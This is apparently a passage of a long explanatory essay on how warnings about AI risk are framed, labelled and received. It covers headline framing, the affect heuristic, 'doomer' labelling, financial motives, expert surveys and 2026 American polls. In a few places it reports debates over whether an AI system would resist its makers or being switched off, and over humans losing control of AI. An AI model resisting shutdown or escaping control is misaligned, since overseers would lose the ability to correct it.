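The data also had a fault. Upworthy probably failed to assign headlines at random in as many as 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total, according to a correction by Aubin Le Quere and Ebersole, who helped publish the data. The teams that had published causal research with the data repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests, and none of their findings changed materially, according to the Upworthy Research Archive (2024).

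A bigger problem with applying the result to AI is that fear didn't affect clicks the way negativity in general did. Words expressing sadness increased clicks, but words expressing fear slightly reduced them, although Robertson and colleagues had predicted an increase. Warnings about AI are more frightening than sad. Upworthy also ran its tests around 2014, when few of its stories can have been about AI, so the tests don't show whether "AI could escape our control" attracts more readers than "AI could cure cancer".

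Still, some editors do cut the hopeful half, as several headlines about Elon Musk showed. They may do so simply because a headline has room for only one point, rather than to get clicks. Readers could then add to the imbalance, since *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that people share gloomier articles more often.

### Why a high risk suggests a low benefit

A reader who sees the headline "Researcher sees one-in-ten chance of losing control of AI" learns about a risk but nothing about AI's possible benefits, such as better cancer treatment. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people fill such gaps with a mental shortcut, the affect heuristic. They consult their overall feeling about a thing instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately. If the feeling is good, they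 judge the risk low and the benefit high, and if it is bad, they do the opposite.

A warning about a technology's risks can easily mislead people into thinking it has few benefits. In many surveys, people rate riskier technologies as less beneficial. But societies tend to ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain, such as cars, are usually useful.

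In their first experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and mobile phones. Half the students could take as long as they liked, and the others had about five seconds for each rating. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the risk and benefit ratings for each item. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions, and 0 that they were unrelated. The average was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. People who have to hurry apparently rely more on their general feeling, which is a disadvantage for anyone whose warning reaches the public through headlines.

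The second experiment tested cause and effect. Over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about each. Depending on the group, the texts described either the risks or the benefits, as either high or low. Among students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record, the average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and the average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had described no benefits.

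Individual students were less predictable than the averages suggest. The texts moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction in only half of all cases. In 45% of those cases, the other rating moved as the theory predicted, and in 23% it moved the opposite way. Both ratings therefore moved as expected in fewer than a quarter of all cases.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how each text about risk or benefit changed people's rating of the other.

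| What people read | Rating the text did not mention | Average change, ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

People who learned only of a high risk lowered their opinion of the benefits by a full point, which is the largest change in the table and the one that matters for Nadia. The third row is a problem for her opponents, because someone who hears Marc Andreessen describe the diseases AI will cure may come to think AI is safer without having learned anything about its safety. The last row contradicts the theory, which predicts that people who learn of a low benefit will see more risk.

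Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment proves that feelings cause the effect. People might simply understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

Surveys about AI find the same inverse relation. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 1,100 people in Germany each rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Statements that people considered riskier also tended to be the ones they considered less useful, with a correlation of −0.52. Some of that is reasonable. For example, one statement was that criminals would misuse AI, which really is both risky and useless to most people. Comparing people is more informative. Those who saw more risk in AI overall also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64.

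*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the same members of the public with 119 academics who work on AI. Among the academics, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was only −0.30. Differences in perceived risk statistically account for about 41% of the variation in perceived benefit among the public and 9% among the academics. The academics were volunteers, mostly from Germany, so the exact gap may not hold elsewhere. Surveys like these also can't show whether seeing more risk made anyone see less benefit.

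These results concern what people believe about a technology, but the reader's remark about Nadia was a claim about what she believes. To get from his own beliefs to hers, he must assume that she connects risk and benefit as he does. That is a reasonable guess if he is judging from people he knows, because most people he has met who find AI dangerous probably expect little good from it. It is a much worse guess about a researcher, and worst about someone like Dario Amodei, who sees the danger and the benefits as results of the same enormous capability.

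The experiments also don't show what happens when people hear both halves of Nadia's statement. Efendic and colleagues gave one group information about both risk and benefit, but left that group out of the analysis because it could not test the inverse relation. The closest evidence about AI is the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, in which people who read both a hopeful and a frightening sentence supported AI about as much as people who read neither. Nadia's full statement might therefore have done her less harm than the headline did.

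### Dislike of the messenger

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on whether people dislike those who bring them bad news. In one, participants learned from another person whether they had won a random draw. Those who lost found this person less likeable, although he or she had no influence on the result. They did not feel the same dislike for bystanders. Dislike of the messenger was stronger when the bad news was unexpected, and it was associated with a belief that the messenger had meant harm. Participants disliked the messenger less when they knew that he or she wished them well.

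Nadia's news is bad and, for many readers, unexpected. The finding about motives also fits the debate about AI, in which Jensen Huang has accused people who give warnings of having hidden motives. But John and her colleagues did not test warnings about AI, and their messengers differed from Nadia in two important ways. They reported something that had already happened, whereas Nadia gives a forecast, which a listener can reject. They were also innocent. If Nadia works for a company that builds the systems she fears, a listener who blamed her for the danger would not be making a psychological error.

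A reader can also dislike someone without thinking her a pessimist. Dislike might make him choose a less flattering word, but that word could just as easily be "arrogant" or "fraud."

Bad news can even improve a speaker's reputation. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile had people read positive and negative book reviews. They thought the negative reviewers were more intelligent, competent and expert, but less likeable. If the same is true of warnings about AI, Nadia's could make her seem clever but cold, and journalists might call her more often. But a reviewer criticises somebody else's book, and people may judge a warning about the speaker's own field differently.

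### What a label adds

Calling Nadia "a doomer" describes her as a kind of person, while saying she thinks there's a 10% chance of losing control describes a belief, which she may change next month. Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman tested this difference on young children in *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers* (1999). For example, some children heard that a girl who ate a lot of carrots was "a carrot-eater", and others heard that she ate carrots whenever she could. The children who heard the noun expected her habit to last longer.

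A description can also change how people hear what someone says next. In an experiment published in 1950, the psychologist Harold Kelley gave students a short note about a visiting speaker. Half the notes called him very warm and the others called him rather cold. All the students then heard the same man speak, but those who expected a cold person found him less considerate and less sociable, and fewer of them joined the discussion.

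Neither experiment was about AI, and adults may take nouns less literally than children do. But suppose a newspaper calls Nadia a doomer, and a month later she lowers her estimate from 10% to 5% because a new safety method has worked. A reader who remembers her estimate will conclude that there is some good news about AI, while one who remembers only the label may conclude that the doomers are backing down. If she raises her estimate to 15% instead, the second reader may think that is just what a doomer would say. Either way, he takes the change as information about Nadia and learns nothing about AI.

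The label also makes it harder for Nadia's opponents to persuade her. They can show her evidence that the chance of losing control is lower than she thinks, but evidence about AI can't settle a dispute about her character. She may well criticize their character in return. If people on each side then come to see their opinion as part of who they are, changing their minds will feel disloyal to their friends.

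Labels are short and can carry useful information about a person's record. They are most useful when they refer to specific forecasts that have failed. If a forecaster has predicted a stock market crash every year for twenty years, investors are right to remember this when she predicts another. "Doomer" covers too many different views to refer to specific failed forecasts, and Nadia, who says she will probably be proved too worried, has not made a forecast that humanity's survival would refute.

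### Where opponents argue about claims and where about character

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, looking for points on which the two could not both be right.

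Of the basic disagreements they found, 40% were about causes, such as whether a system would resist its makers, and 26% were about forecasts. Another 19% concerned present facts and only 11% concerned values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that people can't learn from a mistake that kills them, and he compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. (The two were guests on different episodes, so the researchers constructed this exchange from what each had said.)

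The pessimists also gave reasons for their conclusions. They used slightly more premises than the optimists did, 5.85 on average compared with 5.47. Within each topic, the two sides used a similar mix of facts, forecasts and values.

Before comparing the arguments about existential risk, Koçak and colleagues had to remove 40 pairs in which the same person had given both the optimistic and the pessimistic argument. This overlap complicates sorting people into camps. Some of these guests may have changed their minds between appearances, while others, like Nadia, may have held both views at once.

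The study can't show how often opponents attack each other's character, because it classified only the premises of arguments and had no category for insults. Examples from elsewhere, such as ITIF's Luddite Award, Mark Zuckerberg's remark about "naysayers" and Amodei's about "unserious" doomers, were short and reached the public through press releases, broadcasts and news articles. People may be more likely to attack character when they have one sentence than when they have hours to discuss the claims, but nobody has counted such attacks the same way in both settings.

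Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements about causes and forecasts could harden into conflicts of identity and values. Research can narrow a disagreement about whether AI systems resist being switched off, but it can do much less once people have divided into doomers and their opponents.

### When "pessimist" is the right word

Sometimes the reader is right to hear pessimism. Yampolskiy thinks the problem of controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect everyone to die if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. A newspaper that calls these people pessimists about superintelligence is describing their views accurately, and a longer quotation would not change the impression much.

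Even Nadia's reader is partly right. If he puts the chance of losing control at one in a thousand, her estimate is a hundred times as high as his, and he can fairly call her a pessimist about that risk. But he is wrong to assume that she also expects little good from AI or thinks nothing can be done. He could find out by reading past the headline or asking her how likely the cancer cures are.

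## Whose interests the warnings and the label serve

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Tyler Johnston, who writes for the newsletter Model Republic, both tell the public to look at the financial interests behind the debate over AI. Sacks says a "Doomer Industrial Complex" is pushing for rules that could handicap the United States. Johnston says the attacks on people who warn about AI come largely from the industry and its political allies.

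### The charge that companies warn for profit

*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes Sacks's complex as organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. The Indian Express reports that in August 2026 Sacks also made a more general charge against industry, arguing that governments often regulate because wealthy groups persuade them to write the rules those groups want. This is regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it is meant to restrain.

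At a press briefing in Paris in June 2025, Jensen Huang accused Dario Amodei of believing that only Anthropic should build AI, that AI was too expensive for anyone else to build, and that it was so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs. Huang said safe development had to happen in the open, not "in a dark room". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*).

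A rule can help the company that proposes it even if that company must follow it too. Suppose a law makes every AI developer pay for a safety audit that costs $20 million a year (all the figures here are invented). A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the audit. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40% and probably close, leaving the large company with one less rival. But if the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and gains a small advantage. Whether a proposal would shut out rivals therefore depends on who must comply, who pays and who enforces it. The proposer's sincerity is weak evidence, because a sincere person can draft a law that small companies can't afford to follow.

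Andrew Ng's point that danger attracts investors could also apply to customers, who may assume that software capable of killing everyone can also handle routine work such as accounting.

### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks these charges, and the charge that the warnings distract from present harms, are "clearly false". He gives three reasons in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026): experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, the company leaders were worried before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

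Some of his best examples for the first reason are people who left AI companies. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an AI safety non-profit. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic. Concern for the companies' share prices can't explain why these people spoke out. They may have gained attention and a new career, but they gave up or risked a lot to do so.

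Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is a little generous in the case of Hinton, who had only just left Google. He then adds in brackets that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Here Alexander invites readers to discount LeCun's opinion because of his money, much as Huang invites them to discount Amodei's.

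The evidence for the second reason is strong in Amodei's case. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, he discussed the danger of superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that might eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

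This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell Anthropic's products. Anthropic may still benefit from those fears now, and the laws he supports may be unfair to smaller companies.

The third reason is the weakest, because companies sometimes adopt foolish plans. A plan to win favourable rules by frightening people might have looked clever in 2023 and foolish three years later, under a president who rejects the rules. But recent events make the advertising theory harder to believe. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and its warnings have made it a target for Donald Trump's allies. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) calls this a worry for investors. According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, Anthropic also plans to tell those investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" to humanity.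 That would be strange advertising, although companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks anyway.

### The survey of 1,580 researchers

Alexander bases the claim that outsiders share the concern on a survey by AI Impacts, whose 2023 figures appeared earlier. In December 2024 the group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences. It received 2,052 replies, or about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

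AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had three versions, and each respondent saw one of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 round, prints all three. They asked for the chance that this would result from:

- future AI advances,
- future AI advances within the next 100 years,
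- humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems.

In the new survey, the mean answer to the first version was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter gave 1% or less, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

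The median could have fallen by as much as half if a few more respondents had chosen 5%, because people like round numbers and only 51% gave 10% or more.

A survey with a 10% response rate may also attract the people who care most. In its *FAQ*, which is mainly about the 2023 round, AI Impacts explains that it tried to prevent this by mentioning "the future of AI progress" but no risks in the invitation, and by paying people to take part. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction. The best check is on respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5%, so activists rushing to take part can't explain the 2023 figure. The response rate was 15% that year, and the same check would be useful for the newer survey.

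But if researchers who have barely considered the subject give the same number as everyone else, the number can't rest on much expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. AI Impacts itself treats the answers as rough guesses, useful mainly because many people used to assume that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

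The survey refutes that assumption and makes a purely corporate plot very hard to believe. It gives less support to Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. In 2023, the medians for industry and academia were both at least 5%, but the companies that build the most powerful systems publish less and less in the places where AI Impacts looks for respondents. Their staff are probably underrepresented, so the survey is weak evidence of how insiders and outsiders compare.

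Respondents also disagreed about which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Most respondents (83%) thought AI that helps spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Portfolio reports that in a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Both results can be accurate, since people can take a risk seriously without putting it first. Still, it is rather odd to give extinction or something like it a 10% chance and worry more about deepfakes. Perhaps some respondents don't fully believe the probabilities they gave.

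Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher today. The newest poll can't confirm this, because it had only 103 respondents and used a different question. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked researchers whether self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible and 33% somewhat plausible, while nearly half of all respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*).

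### September 2026

The opposite charge is that people who benefit financially from weak regulation promote the label "doomer" to protect their profits. The best test of this charge is the month when the label was very widely used.

On 8 September Coxon announced his resignation on X and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September.

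Trump answered the next day while visiting Ireland, telling reporters that "a lot of negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*. On social media, he then compared the fears to "Russiagate" and his impeachments. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under-secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold (2026) writes in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration's online campaign casts effective altruists as the enemy.

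The effective altruism movement has ties to AI companies. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was once Dario Amodei's roommate and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most notorious donor, invested early in Anthropic and was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. Both Amodeis say they don't belong to the movement.

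In the week of 21 September, a memo about these ties circulated inside the White House. According to Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also brings up abortion and veganism, without directly tying them to Amodei.

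None of the passages that Curi and Caputo quote addresses whether people could lose control of AI, and someone who cares too much about shrimp could still be right about that. The memo is better evidence that Trump's allies saw Amodei as a useful opponent before the midterm elections, as sources told the two reporters. The hostility had limits. The following Tuesday, Amodei and other executives met Trump at the White House, and Amodei told reporters afterwards that the country could "win safely" (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic CEO cites AI benefits and risks after White House meeting*).

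In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) interprets the administration's attack on effective altruism as an attempt to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The administration feared losing ground to China, and feared that slower AI development would bring down a stock market that AI companies had lifted. Both are real reasons to resist regulation, even for someone who owns no shares.

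### Who promoted the attacks

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out who was spreading this message. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the message. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Each line of attack spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

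Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. Two were political groups affiliated with the industry, Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action. Others included the "All-In" podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. The firm funds some of the political advocacy and invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in the outcome.

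Johnston concludes that this network was largely responsible for the backlash. His evidence shows that the network was vocal, but it can't show how much of the backlash came from it, because he started from accounts that were already attacking people who warn about AI. The timing doesn't prove coordination either, because a resignation that millions of people read about would make critics post at the same time even if they had never spoken to each other. Johnston also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think the fears are industry hype.

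Alexander's tests give much the same result for the critics as for the people they criticise. Many people with nothing to sell doubt the danger, including Timnit Gebru and the quarter of surveyed researchers who put the risk at 1% or less. If the attacks are a plot, they might also be a poor one, since Forlini wonders whether they will give effective altruism its biggest platform yet.

### The money on each side

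People who worry about AI have rich backers. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) lists the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, among effective altruism's main patrons. Anyone who receives part of a sum like the Future of Life Institute's $600 million has a professional and financial interest in the subject, and an organisation that exists to reduce a danger would have to find new work if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

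Some of this money helped build the technology. Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and donors from the movement helped finance Anthropic early on. A donor who still owns part of Anthropic would gain from rules that favoured it, which is the strongest financial argument for Sacks's charge.

On the industry's side, firms such as Andreessen Horowitz fund political groups. Elon Musk is hard to place on either side, since he owns an AI company, says AI might kill everyone, and has spent heavily in support of Trump, who calls that fear a hoax. Even if all the sums were known, they would be hard to compare because they pay for different things. A research grant may pay salaries for years, while campaign money is meant to win one election and make politicians listen afterwards.

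Super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections, must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so American voters can inspect that part of the political money. They can learn less about groups such as Alliance For The Future, which Johnston describes as an anti-regulation "dark-money group", meaning one that doesn't disclose its funders.

### What a motive can and can't show

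A man who sells fire extinguishers has a reason to exaggerate the risk of fire. If he says your kitchen wiring is faulty, he may still be right, but his commission is a reason to ask an electrician who has nothing to sell you.

A little probability theory shows what his motive does change. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that the wiring is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. An honest expert would warn you in 80% of cases where the wiring is dangerous and, by mistake, in 20% of cases where it is safe. Her warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it multiplies the odds by four:

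1/19 × 4 = 4/19, which is a probability of about 17%.

The salesman warns 90% of customers whether or not their wiring is dangerous, so his warning leaves the odds unchanged and the estimated chance of danger should stay at 5%. When people discover that a speaker gains from a warning, they often do something like lowering the estimate to 1%. This is a mistake, because the salesman's motive makes his warning worthless as evidence but doesn't make the wiring any more likely to be safe.

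The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If Huang would call AI safe whether or not it was, his saying so should not change a listener's estimate of the risk. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight, because fewer people would make them without believing them. Coxon's resignation is therefore more informative than a company's press release, though he can still be wrong.

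Motive also matters less when anyone can check the claim. AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community, and says it has little incentive to please its funders because money for such surveys has been easy to find. Funders may still choose groups whose views they already like. But critics can read the questions, examine who responded and run a rival survey.

A speaker's financial interest matters most when outsiders have only the speaker's word. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that people should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Such suspicion is especially useful when a company describes its own conduct. If an AI company says that it tested a model thoroughly, or that it would slow down if its competitors did, the public can't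 check, and the company's profits are a good reason to want evaluators who can.

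## Whether warnings have turned the public against AI

Most Americans are wary of AI. The investor Gavin Baker blames some of the backlash on warnings like Dario Amodei's, while Amodei blames a decades-old distrust of companies and governments. Polls show when opinion changed and among whom, and experiments show how people react just after reading a warning. The evidence suggests that warnings can frighten people and have probably spread the fear of extinction, but it gives less support to the claim that warnings caused the general distrust of AI.

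### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June. In the survey, 52% said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, 9% said more excited than concerned, and 37% said equally concerned and excited.

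In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% said bad and 42% good. Asked about particular dangers, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. The smallest share, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction.

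CBS News and the pollster YouGov polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, just after Amodei had called for a slower pace. Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would misuse them (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*). In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

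### What the wording changes

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that chose their respondents at random. Max Roser, who founded the statistics website Our World in Data, left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because these can be badly wrong. In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap varied a lot.

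The table shows three of his five surveys and a September Reuters/Ipsos poll that he did not include. The poll's figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Poll in 2026 | People asked | Choice | Negative | Positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% | 9% | 38% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% | 11% |
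| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Reuters and Ipsos, September | 1,277 | Negative or positive impact on society | 39% | 11% | 50% |

In Pew's survey, concerned people outnumber excited people by more than five to one. In the October poll, which left almost nobody in the middle, negative answers outnumber positive ones by only 1.4 to one. The October poll's negative share is 5 points higher than Pew's, and its positive share is 33 points higher. The two questions aren't the same, but this suggests that many people with mixed feelings lean towards "good" when they have to choose. Quoting only the 9% in Pew's survey who are excited makes the country sound more hostile to AI than it is.

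Strong feelings are mostly negative, however. In the October poll, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on themselves. In the same poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. In a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 34.7% for the average American.

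Questions about extinction produce even more varied headlines. Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but someone who puts the chance at 1% could also answer "somewhat concerned".

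*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of 2,064 adults polled for Politico from 13 to 15 September saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives a less dramatic breakdown: the largest group, 26%, chose "moderate", while 20% saw a significant risk and 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

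The polls' results are much closer for the stronger answers. In the October poll, 33% see a high risk of extinction. In Politico's, 37% think extinction is a significant risk or almost certain, and in Quinnipiac's, 38% are very concerned about it. So a little over a third of Americans seem to take the risk of extinction very seriously, and roughly another third worry about it somewhat.

### The jump between December 2022 and August 2023

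Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement in six surveys since 2021. The survey dates below come from the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), and the last column lists some of the events discussed earlier.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 18% | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 15% | Release of ChatGPT |
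| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 10% | Pause letter, one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 11% | |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 10% | |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 9% | Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Amodei's essay on risks |

(In 2021 the question mentioned "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others.)

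Almost the whole rise happened in less than eight months. Baker's side can point out that the two most famous warnings about AI came in that period, but so did millions of people's first use of ChatGPT. Teachers began to worry about machine-written essays, and office workers first saw software do part of their job. The December survey came only about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, too early to show what people would think once they knew it well. Separating the two causes would require finding people who had encountered only ChatGPT or only the warnings, and there can't have been many of them by the summer of 2023.

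Polls from that spring don't settle the question. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023) reports that in a YouGov poll in early April, less than two weeks after the pause letter, almost 70% of respondents endorsed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May, 61% of respondents said AI could threaten the future of civilisation. People may have picked up both ideas from the news, or they may have agreed with a cautious-sounding proposal they first heard from the pollster.

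Warnings about AI seem to have had little effect on public opinion before chatbots were widely used. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had been warning since 2014 that AI could end humanity, yet the University of Delaware's *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence* found in March 2020 that most Americans supported developing AI and few wanted to ban it. Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* had reported lower support in 2019, at 41%, but neither survey suggests that the public was panicking.

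This doesn't rule out the warnings of 2023 as a cause of public concern. ChatGPT may have made old warnings believable, in which case neither the product nor the warnings would have raised concern as much alone.

After 2023 the warnings continued, but the overall figure hardly moved. A separate series of surveys by Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). The two years of improvement are hard to reconcile with the idea that every new warning makes the public more hostile.

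### September 2026 as a test

September 2026 is a cleaner test, because warnings were suddenly widespread and no new product on the scale of ChatGPT came out that month. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 39%, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March.

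A rise of 3 points is very little. If the August poll had about as many respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points between the two. But an effect of the warnings could also be hiding in that figure. Suppose that following the news made people 5 percentage points more likely to give the negative answer. The overall share would then rise by

0.69 × 5 ≈ 3.5 points,

which is about what happened. The poll can therefore rule out a huge sudden effect on general opinion, but not a modest one. It also can't show what happens over several months, or separate the warnings from other news about AI, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

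### Parties and countries

Opinion of AI has moved in different directions among Republicans and Democrats. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the parties were level, and in 2026 the figures were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans. Both parties heard about the same open letters, so the warnings alone would not explain why Democrats became the more concerned party. One plausible reason is that Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 as a champion of fast AI development, and people often adjust their opinions to match or oppose a president's.

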